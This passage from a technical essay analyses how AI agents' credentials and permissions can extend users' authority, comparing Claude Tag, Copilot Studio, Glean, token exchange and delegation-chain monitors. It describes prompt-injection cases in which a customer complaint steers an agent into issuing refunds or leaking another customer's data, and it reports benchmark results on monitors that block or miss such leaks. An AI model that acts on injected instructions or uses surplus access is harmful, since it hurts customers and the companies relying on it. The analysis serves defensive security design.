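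Karp had started the thread by asking whether anyone had proved that capability systems exclude confused deputies. William Leslie replied with a simple way to build one, in which the deputy puts all its capabilities in a list and lets the client choose. Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, added that the safety argument holds for a deputy that designates things only by capabilities. Many ordinary programs do not meet this condition, although he thinks most of them are safe anyway.

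Rajani and colleagues proved that capabilities do not prevent every confused deputy attack. They count a program as free of such attacks if, for every sensitive location, the attacker either cannot affect the final value the program writes there or could have written that value directly. Capabilities stop attacks in which the attacker tells the deputy where to write, but not those in which the attacker influences how the deputy uses a capability it already holds. In one of the paper's examples, a trusted program writes either 41 or 42 to a protected location, depending on a yes-or-no value that the attacker controls. The attacker never names the location or supplies a capability, but still determines which number the program writes there.

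An agent that processes complaints is in much the same position. Suppose it holds one capability to issue refunds and another to send replies. A customer's complaint cannot give it a third, but it can influence which of the two the model uses and with what arguments. The paper shows that capabilities would prevent every attack if trusted code never held a capability to anything sensitive that the attacker couldn't already write to, but acknowledges that a programming language with this restriction would be nearly useless. An agent under the same restriction could issue refunds only for people who already had permission to issue them.

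Their alternative is to track where each value came from. The system labels each value with the least trusted source that affected it, and blocks it from being written to a more trusted location. If the labels also cover indirect influence, such as the yes-or-no value in the example, this prevents every attack in their model. Tracking is difficult with a language model because any part of its input may affect any part of its output. A cautious system would have to label everything the model writes after reading a complaint as coming from the customer, which leads back to the rule David C recommends. Siu and colleagues describe a function that would identify exactly which input an action followed, but they present it as an ideal that real defences can only approximate.

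Capabilities are still useful for limiting what a misled model can do. If the agent starts a conversation with only the right to refund 38 euros on order 4417, no complaint can make it refund more. *DelegateGuard* (2026), which presents a design that gives agents capabilities tied to a purpose, proves that narrowing contains several kinds of failure, including agents gaining authority and sending data to unauthorized outside destinations. It also proves that if a destination is authorized and outsiders can observe it, no monitor that ignores the content and quantity of the data can prevent a leak there. For instance, the store's agent may need to read customer records and answer customers by email. If a complaint leads the model to include another customer's address in its answer, the agent has used both capabilities within their limits, and only a check on the text of the email could catch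 the problem.

Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that enforces capabilities all the way from the user to the target system, and they say that combining capabilities with tasks stated in ordinary language is unexplored. A capability for the whole email API would still grant too much, so something has to translate a request such as "refund the broken lamp" into the right to refund one order. If a model does this after reading the customer's complaint, the complaint can influence which rights the agent receives.

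## Agents that act under their own account or their maker's

Some companies deliberately give an agent access that its users lack. In a shared channel, Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, acts under its own accounts, and the requester's permissions in the target system normally make no difference. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026), posted the day after the product's launch in June, acknowledges that a channel member with no access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it, as long as an administrator has given Claude that repository in that channel. The post calls this "unusual" and argues that agents need it to work for whole teams.

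### How Claude Tag assigns access

An administrator sets up an account for Claude in each system. Claude posts in Slack as the Claude app, works on the code-hosting site GitHub as the Claude GitHub App, and uses a service account everywhere else. The administrator then chooses whether each credential applies in one channel, one workspace or all of the company's Slack.

Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access* explains how these levels combine. A channel receives everything an administrator has attached to the channel itself, to its workspace and to all of Slack. If two credentials for the same service apply, Claude uses the one from the narrowest level and does not try the other if the service rejects the request. An administrator can therefore give Claude write access to a data warehouse in the data team's private channel and read-only access in a general channel.

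Everyone Claude answers in a channel gets the same shared access. Anthropic says, "What Claude can do never changes based on who asked." Each channel where a user can instruct Claude therefore counts as a separate agent in the formula for effective authority, with its own K and T.

Suppose the store replaces its own agent with Claude Tag. The store connects the database through a web interface, using the same service account, and attaches the credential to a channel called #support. Mara is in #support, so she can again perform all nine operations. If the channel is public, so can anyone who could join it, which in most Slack workspaces means any member.

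Claude Tag's default settings are broad. According to Anthropic's security documentation, the first credential an administrator adds for a service on the main connectors page applies in all of Slack as soon as they save it. Anyone in a connected workspace can also call on Claude by default, even without a Claude account. Companies on the Enterprise plan can limit Claude to people with certain roles, but Anthropic says they cannot limit it to a list of people in one channel.

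In a one-to-one direct message, by contrast, Claude runs on the member's own Claude account and uses that member's own connections to other systems. Mara's refund would go through in #support, but it would fail in a direct message because her database login cannot write to the refunds table. If a member has not connected a Claude account, their direct messages use Claude's shared accounts for a limited time, with the access that a new channel in the same workspace would have.

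Since the launch, Anthropic has also allowed personal connections in channels. If a task needs something that only the requester's account can reach, such as their calendar, Claude can ask to use that account. It then works with the requester's permissions and records the work under their name. Requests from other people in the thread cannot use the connection. The personal connection adds to the channel's shared access without restricting it. Anthropic notes that Claude can still read and summarize a document for the requester if the channel's account can open it, even when the requester's own account cannot.

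According to Anthropic's current documentation, Claude does not answer by default in channels that a company shares with another company. If an administrator turns it on, Claude can use credentials attached directly to the channel for anyone it answers there, including the other company's staff. This includes credentials that an administrator attached before the companies began sharing the channel. If the store shared #support with its courier firm and turned Claude on there, the courier's staff could ask for refunds too.

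### Anthropic's case and the objections

Anthropic's argument starts with work that continues after the requester has gone. It estimates that the length of task an agent can reliably complete alone has been doubling roughly every four months. Agents now schedule some of their own work, and they may react to events when the requester is offline. This is a good reason to give an agent a credential that does not depend on anyone's login session, but a weaker reason to ignore the requester's permissions. In Claude Tag, administrators can see who created each scheduled routine, so a system could check that person's permissions even when the work runs unattended. The argument does not apply to Mara's refund request, because she is at her desk when she makes it.

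Anthropic also notes that several people may steer one task. In its example, three engineers and a product manager debug a problem together in a channel, and no one person's permissions would always be the right ones to apply. Claude Tag avoids choosing one person's permissions by attaching access to the channel.

The main objection is that joining a channel then becomes a way to gain access. Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag’s access model in Slack* (2026), an analysis by a security company, advises organisations to review channel membership together with the credentials attached to the channel, and to require approval for invitations to sensitive channels. It also states that channel invitations "do not confer new permissions on the invitee". This is true in Miller and Shapiro's sense of permission, because the invitee's own accounts stay the same. But the invitee's authority grows to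 include everything Claude can do in the channel.

Borah (2026), in *7 Claude Tag Security Risks*, an article on the Cloud Security Alliance's website, observes that people also join channels for visibility or convenience, and that companies rarely map who can use each channel's agent. In Borah's example, a product manager triggers the rollback of a software deployment, which they could not do themselves. Borah works for Akto, a company that sells security software for agents, and so has a commercial interest in the problem, but Anthropic gives much the same warning in its own documentation, that a public channel's join policy becomes the access control for whatever an administrator attaches there. An administrator can also attach credentials to every channel whose name matches a pattern, such as all names that start with "inc-" for incidents. Anyone who can rename a channel can then give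 it those credentials or remove them.

Tenable compares Claude Tag with deploy bots and workflow automations, which have long used their own accounts. Claude Tag also has its own account, but those bots usually perform a few fixed steps, while Claude will attempt anything a member asks for that its account allows. Slack's own GitHub integration is in some ways a closer comparison because it also serves many people in one channel. However, it uses each person's own GitHub token, so it can access only what that person can.

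The point about several people steering an agent has weakened since Anthropic introduced personal connections in channels. Claude Tag now separates different members' requests within a thread, so it can often identify whose request it is carrying out. The difficulty remains for tasks that several people shape together.

Anthropic also argues that a shared account protects employees from one another. If an agent in a shared channel held Mara's email login, a colleague might get it to read her mail. Without personal credentials, Anthropic says, a shared channel "can never become a side door into someone's private documents". This is a real advantage, but it depends on which account the administrator connects. Tenable found in July that for services such as Google Drive, Claude Tag reused the login of the administrator who connected them. If that was the administrator's everyday account, everyone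 in the channel could reach the administrator's files. Anthropic's set-up guide now tells administrators to create a dedicated account for each service.

Everyone in a channel sees Claude's replies, including people to whom the source system would never show the data. Using a shared account does not prevent this, and Borah treats it as a separate risk. The same problem arises with personal connections. Claude checks results from a member's own account for sensitive content before posting them, and members can choose to review every result first. Anthropic describes the check as "a screen, not a guarantee", and it does not test whether the other people in the channel have the same access as the requester.

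### Whose name appears in the log

Anthropic's remaining argument is that giving Claude its own account in each system lets that system's log separate Claude's actions from those of employees. If an agent borrows its users' logins, an entry under Mara's name could be something she did herself or something the agent did for her. If the agent has its own accounts, a security team can also cut it off by revoking them, without affecting anyone's personal login.

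A log under the agent's name has the opposite weakness, since it leaves out the person who made the request. If Mara asks Claude for a refund, the database records that Claude's service account added a row but does not mention Mara. To find her, an investigator would have to match the time of the entry to a conversation in Slack. Tracing a request is easier on GitHub, where each of Claude's pull requests (proposed code changes) links to the thread it came from.

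Anthropic's *Review what Claude Tag has done* stated in July that there was "no per-action log of every task and who asked", and Anthropic's current documentation repeats this. Borah's later article incorrectly says that Anthropic's own log ties each task to a requester. Anthropic also warns that its export of Claude's network requests can miss some, so a missing entry does not prove that Claude made no request. Companies on the Enterprise plan can retrieve transcripts of the prompts, tool calls and results, which should usually be enough to reconstruct what happened.

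Claude Tag's logs are therefore good evidence of which program acted but poor evidence of who made the request. The gateway that Kumar and colleagues describe also attaches a service account, yet it records both identities, so using a service account does not have to cause this problem.

### When a shared account adds nothing

These arguments may justify giving an agent its own account, but they don't settle what that account should be able to do. Anthropic's post reports that the teams that get the most out of Claude grant it generous access from the start, because a single answer may draw on a Slack thread, a ticket and a database query. Borah recommends starting with read-only access and expanding it only when there is evidence of need. Anthropic's post also mentions a much stricter option, in which administrators "scope each channel's profile to the least-privileged member".

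The strict option removes the problem of excess authority altogether. Let M be the set of people who can instruct the agent in a channel. For a member u, E(u) equals D(u) exactly when the agent's reach K ∩ T lies within D(u). For this to hold for every member, the agent may perform only operations that all of them can already perform directly:

K ∩ T ⊆ ⋂ᵤ∈M D(u)

A credential that allows only these operations meets the condition whatever tools the agent has. If everyone else has all of one member's permissions, the safe operations are that member's permissions. Sometimes there is no such member, and the safe set is then smaller than any member's permissions.

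The condition also prevents replies from exposing data to people who lack access to it, at least as long as the replies stay in the channel. Everyone there could have read the same data directly and combined it in the same way.

Suppose a supervisor's own login at the store can read all three tables and write to the refunds table. The drawback is that the operations the agent can safely have then depend on who else is in the channel.

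| Members of the channel | Safe operations for the agent |
|---|---|
| supervisors | read orders, read customers, read refunds, write refunds |
| supervisors and Mara | read orders |
| supervisors, Mara and a warehouse worker who can read only stock levels | none |

With Mara in the channel, the agent can look up order 4417 for a supervisor, but it cannot issue the refund or find the customer's address. The supervisor has to do both by hand in the database. Each new member either shrinks the safe set or leaves it unchanged, so the agent tends to be least useful in large, mixed channels, which are the ones Anthropic designed it for.

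The store could create a private channel for supervisors and attach a credential with their four permissions. The agent could then do everything there that a supervisor can do in the database, without adding to anyone's authority. But if somebody adds Mara to the channel to keep her informed, she gains three operations. If the store withdraws one supervisor's permission to issue refunds but leaves that person in the channel, they can still issue refunds through the agent. An administrator would have to check that every member holds all four permissions after each change to the channel's membership in Slack or to a member's permissions in the database.

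For a public channel, M must include everyone who could join. A credential that applies in all of Slack is safe only if everyone who can instruct Claude may already do everything the credential allows. That may be true of reading the staff handbook but is unlikely to be true of reading customer records.

Information can also spread beyond where the credential applies. Claude saves notes from public channels and can read them in every other channel of the workspace, so something it learned in one public channel may appear in an answer elsewhere. It can read notes from a private channel only in that channel.

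Personal connections make the strict option less limiting. If the store offered its database as a personal connection, a supervisor in #support could let Claude use the supervisor's own login for a refund, while Mara's requests would still run on a shared account that can only read orders. Scheduled work would not benefit, because Claude runs it with only the channel's access.

An agent can make misuse harder to trace even when it gives no one new authority. A supervisor who could already send money to a friend directly can ask the agent to do it instead, and the database will then record the agent's name rather than the supervisor's.

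### Tools that run on their maker's login

In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a shared credential may belong to the employee who built the agent, whom Microsoft calls its maker. If the maker connects a tool with their personal login, the agent uses that login for everyone who chats with it. Microsoft warns in its documentation that users may then be able to retrieve information or perform actions that only the maker's account permits.

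For such a tool, K is whatever the maker's login allows. Suppose the store's database administrator builds an agent that answers questions about deliveries and connects it with their own login. That login has all the permissions the administrator needs for their job, most of them unrelated to deliveries. If the tool accepts any SQL statement, every user of the agent gets those permissions and any the administrator later receives. The log is also worse than Claude Tag's, because if Mara requests a refund, the database attributes it to the administrator, who may not even have been working at the time.

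These arrangements often begin as a convenience. In a list of ten common mistakes in configuring agents, Microsoft (2026) explains that makers may use their own login while testing, and that the published agent then keeps running with it. The post opens with a help desk agent whose maker, a support worker, connects it to a company database and does not require users to authenticate because only colleagues will use it. According to Microsoft, this agent carries more than half of the ten risks.

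Microsoft recommends using the maker's login for low-risk tools, such as one that looks up the support team's phone number by postal code or fetches a weather forecast. If only certain people should have access to the data, it recommends that each user sign in. This advice is close to the least-privileged condition, since every user is allowed to see a weather forecast.

Microsoft's statements about the default setting seem to conflict. The post on common mistakes says that the maker's login is the default for "certain tools", which it does not name, but later says that tools use the end user's credentials by default. Microsoft's page on the product's security scan says that connectors, which link an agent to other services, and flows, which are automated sequences of steps, start with the end user's credentials. A maker who changes this gets a warning. Administrators can restrict which of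 the two options makers may choose, but both are allowed by default.

Sources also disagree about when this block became available. HandsOnTek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio* reproduces a notice that set general availability for September 19, 2025, while copies published by itelio give October 30, 2025 and August 25, 2026. The dates differ because Microsoft rescheduled general availability. According to its release plan, the block has been in public preview since September 3, 2025, and general availability is set for August 2026, so administrators could use the preview well before general availability.

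Using the block switches all affected agents to their users' credentials at once, and people have to sign in to each connected service. Agents that run on a schedule or in the background fail because nobody is present to sign in, which supports Anthropic's point about unattended work. Microsoft has been working on less drastic measures. itelio reproduces a notice of a preview, planned for July 2026, that stops makers from sharing agents that rely on unsafe credentials, such as the maker's own. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* lists another preview that gives each agent its own identity in Entra, the company's system for managing logins.

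### Service credentials as an option

Glean also offers workplace agents, but its default is the opposite of Claude Tag's. Its agents run with the permissions of whoever invokes them and appear as that person in connected systems. A company can instead attach a service credential, which gives the agent its own account and the same permissions no matter who invokes it.

Two of Glean's reasons are similar to Anthropic's. Logs can separate automated activity from human activity, and scheduled work does not fail silently when somebody's token expires. The third reason is that an agent running as an executive inherits all of the executive's access, even if the task needs very little of it, whereas an administrator can limit a service credential to the task. Glean also argues that when agents need more access, companies often give more people direct access, even though one agent with a limited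 account could have done the job.

This last point is perhaps the best argument for giving an agent access that its users lack. In the earlier example, the store's policy lets support staff refund broken goods for up to 50 euros. If the agent may use only Mara's permissions, the store has to let her login write to the refunds table. She could then open the database herself and add a refund of any size. If the agent has its own account and its only refund tool enforces the limit, Mara gains only the ability to make small refunds. The second design violates the least-privileged condition, yet it leaves Mara with less authority than the first. The argument is weaker if the target system can enforce the 50-euro limit on Mara's own login, because the store could then let her make small refunds directly.

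Glean's service credentials also avoid two of the problems with Claude Tag. An administrator sets an audience for each credential, which determines who can attach it to agents and who can run those agents. The store could therefore restrict the refund agent to support staff, regardless of which channels other employees join. Glean's audit log also records each agent action with the person or schedule that started the run, so an investigator could see that Mara had asked for the refund. However, everyone in the audience gets the same access, so a trainee could do as much through the agent as a supervisor.

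## Agents limited by the permissions of the person asking

An agent can instead work within the requester's permissions, as Glean's agents do by default. Mara's request to refund order 4417 would then fail in the chat for the same reason it fails when she logs in to the database herself. This works only if the database, or a gateway in front of it, can identify Mara as the requester.

### Impersonation and delegation

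*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), an internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, describes two ways of passing on a user's identity. Under impersonation, the agent receives a credential that identifies only Mara. Within the limits of that credential, the database cannot tell the agent from her. Under delegation, the credential identifies both Mara and the agent acting for her.

Mara's permissions can apply equally well under either arrangement. Delegation produces a better log, because the database can record that the agent acted for Mara. It also lets the database treat her own actions and the agent's differently. For instance, the database could let a supervisor delete a record by hand but reject the same deletion from an agent.

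### A token exchange, step by step

Suppose the store puts its database behind a web interface that accepts tokens, and Mara asks the agent for the refund. The tokens below follow the standard's example of delegation, with the store's names filled in. Real tokens also have an expiry time and a signature.

1. **The incoming token.** When Mara signs in, the store's authorization server, the program that issues tokens, gives the chat application a token about her. `sub` is the subject, `aud` is the system the token is meant for, and `may_act` names a program that may act for her.

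```
{
  "iss": "https://login.store.example",
  "aud": "https://login.store.example",
  "sub": "mara",
  "scope": "orders:read refunds:write",
  "may_act": { "sub": "store-agent" }
}
```

2. **The exchange request.** The host software sends this token to the authorization server together with a second token that identifies the agent. It also names the database as the place where it wants to use the result. The server can require the host software to authenticate itself. Without that, Jones and colleagues warn, anyone who stole Mara's token could trade it for others.

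3. **The server's decision.** The server validates both tokens, can use `may_act` to check that this agent may act for Mara, and applies whatever policy the store has set. It may refuse, or grant less than the host software asked for.

4. **The new token.** The subject is still Mara, and a new field, `act`, names the agent as the current actor.

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.store.example",
  "aud": "https://db.store.example",
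  "sub": "mara",
  "scope": "orders:read refunds:write",
  "act": { "sub": "store-agent" }
}
```

5. **The check at the database.** The web interface verifies the signature, the intended recipient and the expiry time. The scope covers writing refunds, because supervisors use the same agent. The interface then looks up Mara's role, which allows her only to read orders, and rejects the request.

If the host software leaves out the agent's token in step 2, the standard permits only impersonation, and the new token has no `act` field.

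The interface would have rejected the refund even without that field, because Mara's role didn't permit it. A different interface could receive the same token, check the permissions of `store-agent`, use Mara's name only in its log, and accept the refund. Under the standard, a target system may consider the current actor, but each deployment sets its own policy. To limit abuse, Jones and colleagues suggest restricting the token's scope and keeping its lifetime short.

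Systems record the actor in different ways. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft from April 2026, says this inconsistency forces companies to rely on private conventions. It proposes a common format that separates the registered software, the person who authorizes the action and the actor who carries it out. This would make it easier for a target system to find the person whose permissions it should check, though the system would still have to check them.

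### The intersection rule

In step 5, the web interface applied the intersection rule, under which an agent may do only what both its own credential and the requester's permissions allow. The agent's reach now depends on who is asking. For a user u it is

K ∩ T ∩ D(u)

and the user's effective authority becomes

E(u) = D(u) ∪ (K ∩ T ∩ D(u)) = D(u).

The second equality holds because everything in K ∩ T ∩ D(u) is already in D(u). It holds no matter how powerful the credential is or how many agents the user can instruct, as long as all the agents follow the rule.

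The store's original agent has all nine permissions and the unrestricted `run_query` tool. If it is limited by the permissions of the person asking, it can only read orders when Mara asks, so her effective authority falls from nine operations to one. When a supervisor asks, the same agent can read all three tables and write to the refunds table. The store no longer has to choose a credential that suits the least-privileged member of a channel.

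The rule also solves much of the problem of combined reads, because Mara could have read every source herself. But the agent may still find in seconds something she would never have had the patience to look for.

K and T still matter even though E(u) no longer depends on them. If a customer's complaint contains an injected instruction, that instruction can make the agent do anything in K ∩ T ∩ D(u), where u is the supervisor who asked it to read the complaint. That set contains only three read operations if the agent has a read-only credential, but it includes refunds if the agent has the full one.

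The rule would also block the 50-euro refunds that support staff could make through a narrow tool, unless the store widened their direct permissions or made an exception.

### Three designs that use the person's permissions

NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model*, part of a reference design for companies that run agents, is close to the intersection rule. The agent works with a subset of the end user's permissions, "never a separate authority", and a record for each engagement defines that subset. Before the agent can act, the network must allow it to reach the service, the service must accept the credential, and the agent must have permission for that category of action. In ticketing systems and databases, NVIDIA recommends letting an agent search, read and draft updates, but requiring a review before it changes anything. The three access conditions restrict K and T, while the subset requirement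 makes the agent's authority depend on D(u). The design leaves companies to implement these requirements for each service.

Agent Studio, from the data catalog company Alation, normally runs a person's request as that person, and each service checks their permissions again. Alation's *Security Overview* names one exception, at the data warehouse, where a stored credential replaces the user's token.

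An agent's access to a data warehouse depends on whose credential it uses. Alation's *Identity and permissions* explains that Agent Studio gives priority to the user's own warehouse credential, so the warehouse applies that person's restrictions, down to individual rows and columns. An administrator can instead enable a shared service account for a particular data product, a packaged set of data. Everyone using that account has the same warehouse access. The warehouse's log names only the account, but Alation records who made the request.

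With a shared account, the user's catalog permissions decide whether she can open the data product, but her warehouse permissions no longer limit what she sees in it. The overview's assurance that an agent reaches only what its user could already open is therefore correct for Alation's catalog but can fail for data in the warehouse. However, the shared account is an exception that an administrator has to enable.

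Azure SRE Agent is Microsoft's agent for diagnosing and repairing cloud systems. Before each action, according to Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, it checks whether its managed identity, a service account that Azure creates for it, has the necessary role. If so, it uses that account. If not, it asks to use a person's permissions through an on-behalf-of flow. Only someone with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve this request.

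The result is closer to a union than an intersection, because an action can go ahead if either the agent's own account or permissions lent by an administrator allow it. The requester's own Azure permissions don't matter in the first case, and they matter in the second only if the requester is the administrator. If the store's agent worked this way with its nine-permission account, Mara's refund would succeed on the first attempt.

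This arrangement lets a company give the agent a read-only account and have an administrator lend it more access when something has to be restarted, so the agent does not hold write access all the time. The administrator has to click "Grant permissions", which makes the extra access visible. In a longer investigation, however, the agent reuses the borrowed token for every operation in that task, so one click can cover actions the administrator did not foresee.

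| Design | What the agent could do when Mara asks |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | a chosen subset of D(Mara) |
| Alation, with her own warehouse credential | D(Mara) ∩ T |
| Alation, with a shared account | K ∩ T, within data products she may open |
| Azure SRE Agent | K ∩ T, and part of D(administrator) ∩ T if an administrator agrees |

### Claude Tag's announced check

Anthropic has announced plans to add the intersection rule to Claude Tag, which currently doesn't check the requester's permissions in shared channels. Its June post on agent identity describes an "identity-aware overlay" under which Claude would act only if both the channel's access and the requesting user's own permissions allowed the action. In #support, this would stop Mara's refund but allow a supervisor's.

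Anthropic's public documents indicate that the check had not shipped by early December 2026. The current documentation still describes access in a channel as independent of who asks. The *Release notes* (2026) contain no announcement of the check up to November 12. The November 5 entry mentions unspecified "additional access controls" for Enterprise plans, which leaves a little doubt. Borah's article for the Cloud Security Alliance also listed the overlay as announced but unavailable.

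Companies on the Enterprise plan can already use a different control, role settings, to determine who can invoke Claude. These settings might exclude Mara altogether, but if she is allowed to invoke Claude, they do not check her request against her database role. Personal connections do apply the requester's permissions, though Anthropic initially made them available in channels to only a limited number of organisations.

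The overlay is probably harder to build than either alternative, because Claude would need to find out what each requester is allowed to do in every connected system, including systems where that person has never linked an account.

### Several people in one thread

The intersection rule requires a single user, u. In a chat, each message has a sender, so software can look up the sender's permissions again for each request. CopilotKit's *Identity and Memory*, documentation for a toolkit for building agents, recommends testing this with two people in one conversation to confirm that the software matches each message to the right account.

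If Mara starts a refund and a supervisor approves it, either person could count as the requester. CopilotKit has a setting for whose personal context the agent uses after an approval, with "initiator" for the person who started the workflow and "actor" for the one who approved it. If a store chose permissions the same way, the refund would fail under "initiator" and succeed under "actor". "Actor" seems right if the supervisor can see the amount and the order before approving, because the supervisor could have issued the refund directly.

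It is harder to say who is asking when one person's text shapes another person's request. Suppose Mara posts a list of twenty refunds and a supervisor replies, "Claude, please sort these out." The refunds go through under the supervisor's permissions, although Mara chose every one. According to Anthropic's *Personal connectors in channels*, when Claude uses a member's personal connection in a channel, it is designed to take direction only from that member and to treat other people's posts as information. Thread replies from members whose role excludes them reach Claude with a label marking the exclusion. Claude may read these replies as context but, Anthropic says, does not act on them. The label is useful, but the model still has to separate information from instructions in the text it reads.

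A stricter system could limit the agent to actions that everyone whose text it has read is permitted to take. This would be safe against Mara's list, but a single comment from a warehouse worker would stop a supervisor's refund. It would also push people to work in private threads, where the agent would see less of the information it needs.

If a supervisor asks for a customer's address in #support, the rule lets the agent look it up, but Mara can see the reply too. So E(u) = D(u) holds only if everyone who sees a result could have read it themselves. The same applies to anything the agent remembers and later repeats to someone else.

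### Scheduled work

A scheduled job can run under a person's permissions when nobody is signed in. Jones and colleagues allow the authorization server to issue a refresh token, which software can use to get new access tokens after the original credential has expired. One reason they give is that some work happens with no user present. The store could therefore run a nightly report with the permissions of the supervisor who created it.

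If that supervisor changes jobs, the report either stops or loses access to some of its data. This is inconvenient but usually correct, since the supervisor no longer has permission to see that data. If the report belongs to the company rather than one employee, it makes more sense to give it its own account. Alation offers this for automated integrations, which run with a role that an administrator assigns to the application. Alation advises choosing the role deliberately because it limits everything the integration can reach.

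Under either arrangement, it matters who can edit the job's instructions. If Mara can edit the prompt of a nightly report that runs with a supervisor's permissions, she can use those permissions every night. Alation calls such automated sequences "flows", and only its two highest administrator roles may edit or trigger other people's flows. Claude Tag's routines use the channel's shared access, so they do not give users one person's permissions, but they do not follow the intersection rule either.

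### Services without per-user accounts

Some services give a company a single account or API key. If the store's courier firm does this, Mara has no permissions of her own in the firm's booking system, so D(Mara) contains none of that system's operations. Applied literally, the intersection rule would then forbid the agent from booking a courier for anyone.

The store can list what each employee may do, such as letting support staff book a return parcel but only supervisors cancel a collection, and have a gateway enforce it. The gateway's list then replaces D(u). This can work well, but nobody else checks the list, so an error in it may go unnoticed until someone uses it. With a database login, the agent's limits follow from permissions that the store already maintains for other reasons. The check on service accounts that Kumar and colleagues describe is a coarser version of the gateway's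 list.

### Permissions that change during a task

An administrator may withdraw the requester's permission while an agent is still working. The effect depends on when the target system looks up the permission. If it does so for every call, the agent's next call fails. Alation handles roles this way, so a role change applies from the next request.

If the target system relies on the scope in a token, a withdrawn permission still works until the token expires. A token exchange is a one-time event, and Jones and colleagues caution that it creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so revoking the first may not revoke the second unless the company has built that in. Their examples include tokens that last an hour and one that lasts a minute. Suppose a supervisor's agent obtains a token covering refunds at 10:00, and the supervisor loses the right to issue refunds at 10:05.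 With a one-hour token, the supervisor could keep issuing refunds through the agent for another 55 minutes. A one-minute token would already have expired, and the server could refuse to issue another.

Revoking shared credentials involves a similar delay. After an administrator deletes a bundle of credentials from Claude Tag, running sessions may keep a revoked credential for a short time.

### Injected text within the person's permissions

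Under the intersection rule, injected text can trigger only actions the requester could have taken. This limit is strong for Mara but weak for the database administrator. The rule does not stop an injected refund if the requester is a supervisor, because supervisors may issue refunds.

A person's permissions cover their whole job, but a single task needs only a fraction of them. The supervisor who wants a summary of a complaint does not need the agent to have any control over refunds. Limiting the agent to the permissions the task needs would therefore be safer than limiting it only to the person's permissions, provided that something other than the model sets the limit before the model reads the complaint.

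### Chains of agents

The same reasoning applies when an agent hands part of its work to another. Let R₀ be what the first agent may do for the user, R₁ what it passes to the second, and so on. If authority can only shrink, then

D(u) ⊇ R₀ ⊇ R₁ ⊇ R₂ ⊇ …

and E(u) = D(u) survives a chain of any length, subject to the same condition about who sees the results. If even one agent adds authority of its own, everyone who can send requests down the chain gains it, as Mara did when the finance agent accepted anything from the store's agent. Shrinking also limits the damage if one agent reads injected text, since the agents after it can do no more than it could.

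Companies often build a specialised agent, such as a finance agent, to do something that other agents cannot. Under the shrinking rule, however, a coordinating agent can ask the finance agent to pay a supplier only if the coordinator itself has authority to pay suppliers. The coordinator may therefore end up holding the permissions of every agent it delegates to. The user can avoid this by authorizing the finance agent directly for one payment, though this adds a step.

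Token exchange can record a chain of actors by nesting one `act` field inside another, with the latest actor on the outside. The earlier actors are included only as history, so the target system must ignore them when it decides on access. The standard allows each exchange to narrow the scope but does not require it, so *Delegation Without Trust*, dated August 31, 2026, rates it as only partly meeting the requirement that each delegation must narrow authority. The paper also found no built-in limits on delegated authority in the default settings of three frameworks for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen.

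It proposes a broker, a program between the agents and their tools. When one agent delegates to another, the broker issues a new short-lived token that covers only the subtask and works only for the receiving agent. Only that agent may delegate further. Every tool call passes through the broker, which checks the token without consulting the model and records the chain of delegation. If someone revokes a token, the tokens derived from it stop working too.

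The paper tested the broker in 2,000 random scenarios with 8,100 possible actions. A compromised helper agent could perform all 8,100 with an ordinary shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The researchers chose how many actions existed and how small the tasks were, so the size of this gap means little by itself. The more useful result is that the number of actions the helper could perform depended on its task and did not grow with the environment. The broker also accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. It did accept a stolen token from an attacker who could also present the identity of the agent it belonged to, so the design protects against stolen tokens only if it checks agents' identities reliably.

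The tests did not include a live model, and the researchers had not yet integrated the broker into any of the frameworks. They work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles. The paper reports that the broker blocks the confused deputy. It does this by confining the agent to its delegated task, so an agent whose task is to issue refunds could still issue the wrong one.

*DelegateGuard* (October 2026) restricts more than which tools an agent can use. Each grant specifies a holder, a purpose, the kinds of data the agent may handle, the operations it may perform, the destinations it may send data to, and how many further times it may delegate. A child grant must stay within its parent's limits and allow fewer further delegations. In the paper's example, an agent that summarizes a confidential contract passes the formatting to a helper, which may transform the text and send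 it to the user. If the helper follows an instruction in the contract to send the text to an outside address as well, the monitor denies the request because that address is not in the grant. Revoking a grant also revokes all grants below it, which matters if a helper resumes work after the user has cancelled the task.

The monitor blocked all 45 attacks in the basic benchmark and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. The paper rightly treats this as a check that the program follows its own rules, because each attack was designed to break one of them. Without the monitor, two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, respectively. Those rates may not apply to current frontier models, but the monitor's decisions do not depend on the model.

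In a harder test, agents could exchange messages over several turns and try again after a denial. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs without the monitor and in 9 with it, while every legitimate task still succeeded. All nine leaks came from code review, where the agent's permitted output was a comment that outsiders could read. In a separate test of complete workflows, data leaked at the same rate, 20%, with a plain list of permitted destinations as with DelegateGuard. But DelegateGuard stopped all ten attempts to act after a revocation or to send the wrong kind of data to a permitted destination, while the plain list stopped none.

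Shrinking keeps later grants within the first one, but if the first grant exceeds the user's own permissions, later grants can too. In DelegateGuard, a trusted component outside the model sets the first grant. In practice, this component would draw on company policy and the user's confirmation. The researchers varied the component's output while keeping the monitor the same. None of the 45 attacks succeeded with a minimal first grant, but 30 succeeded when the researchers added one outside address to it for convenience.

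## Narrowing the credential

The 30 attacks that got past DelegateGuard all relied on an address that the task did not need. The usual name for such a surplus is excess privilege, meaning whatever a credential allows beyond what the task needs. If N is the set of operations that a task needs, and K is again the set that the credential allows, the excess is

K \ N,

that is, every operation in K that is not in N. Counting Monday's orders takes one operation, "read orders". The service account behind the store's agent allows nine, so the excess is eight.

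Mara also gains eight operations through the agent, but that figure comes from comparing the agent's reach with her own permissions, so it can differ from the credential's excess for a task. A credential with only "read orders" and "write refunds", the two operations a refund takes, has no excess for that task, yet Mara could still use it to issue refunds. An agent that follows the intersection rule gives a supervisor no new authority, but if the supervisor only wants Monday's count, the agent has three operations it doesn't need.

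Excess privilege matters even when it gives nobody more authority, because an injected instruction or a misunderstanding can lead the agent to use it. Agents also tend to use it unprompted. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, even though a weaker one would have been enough.

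### Tasks without a single minimum

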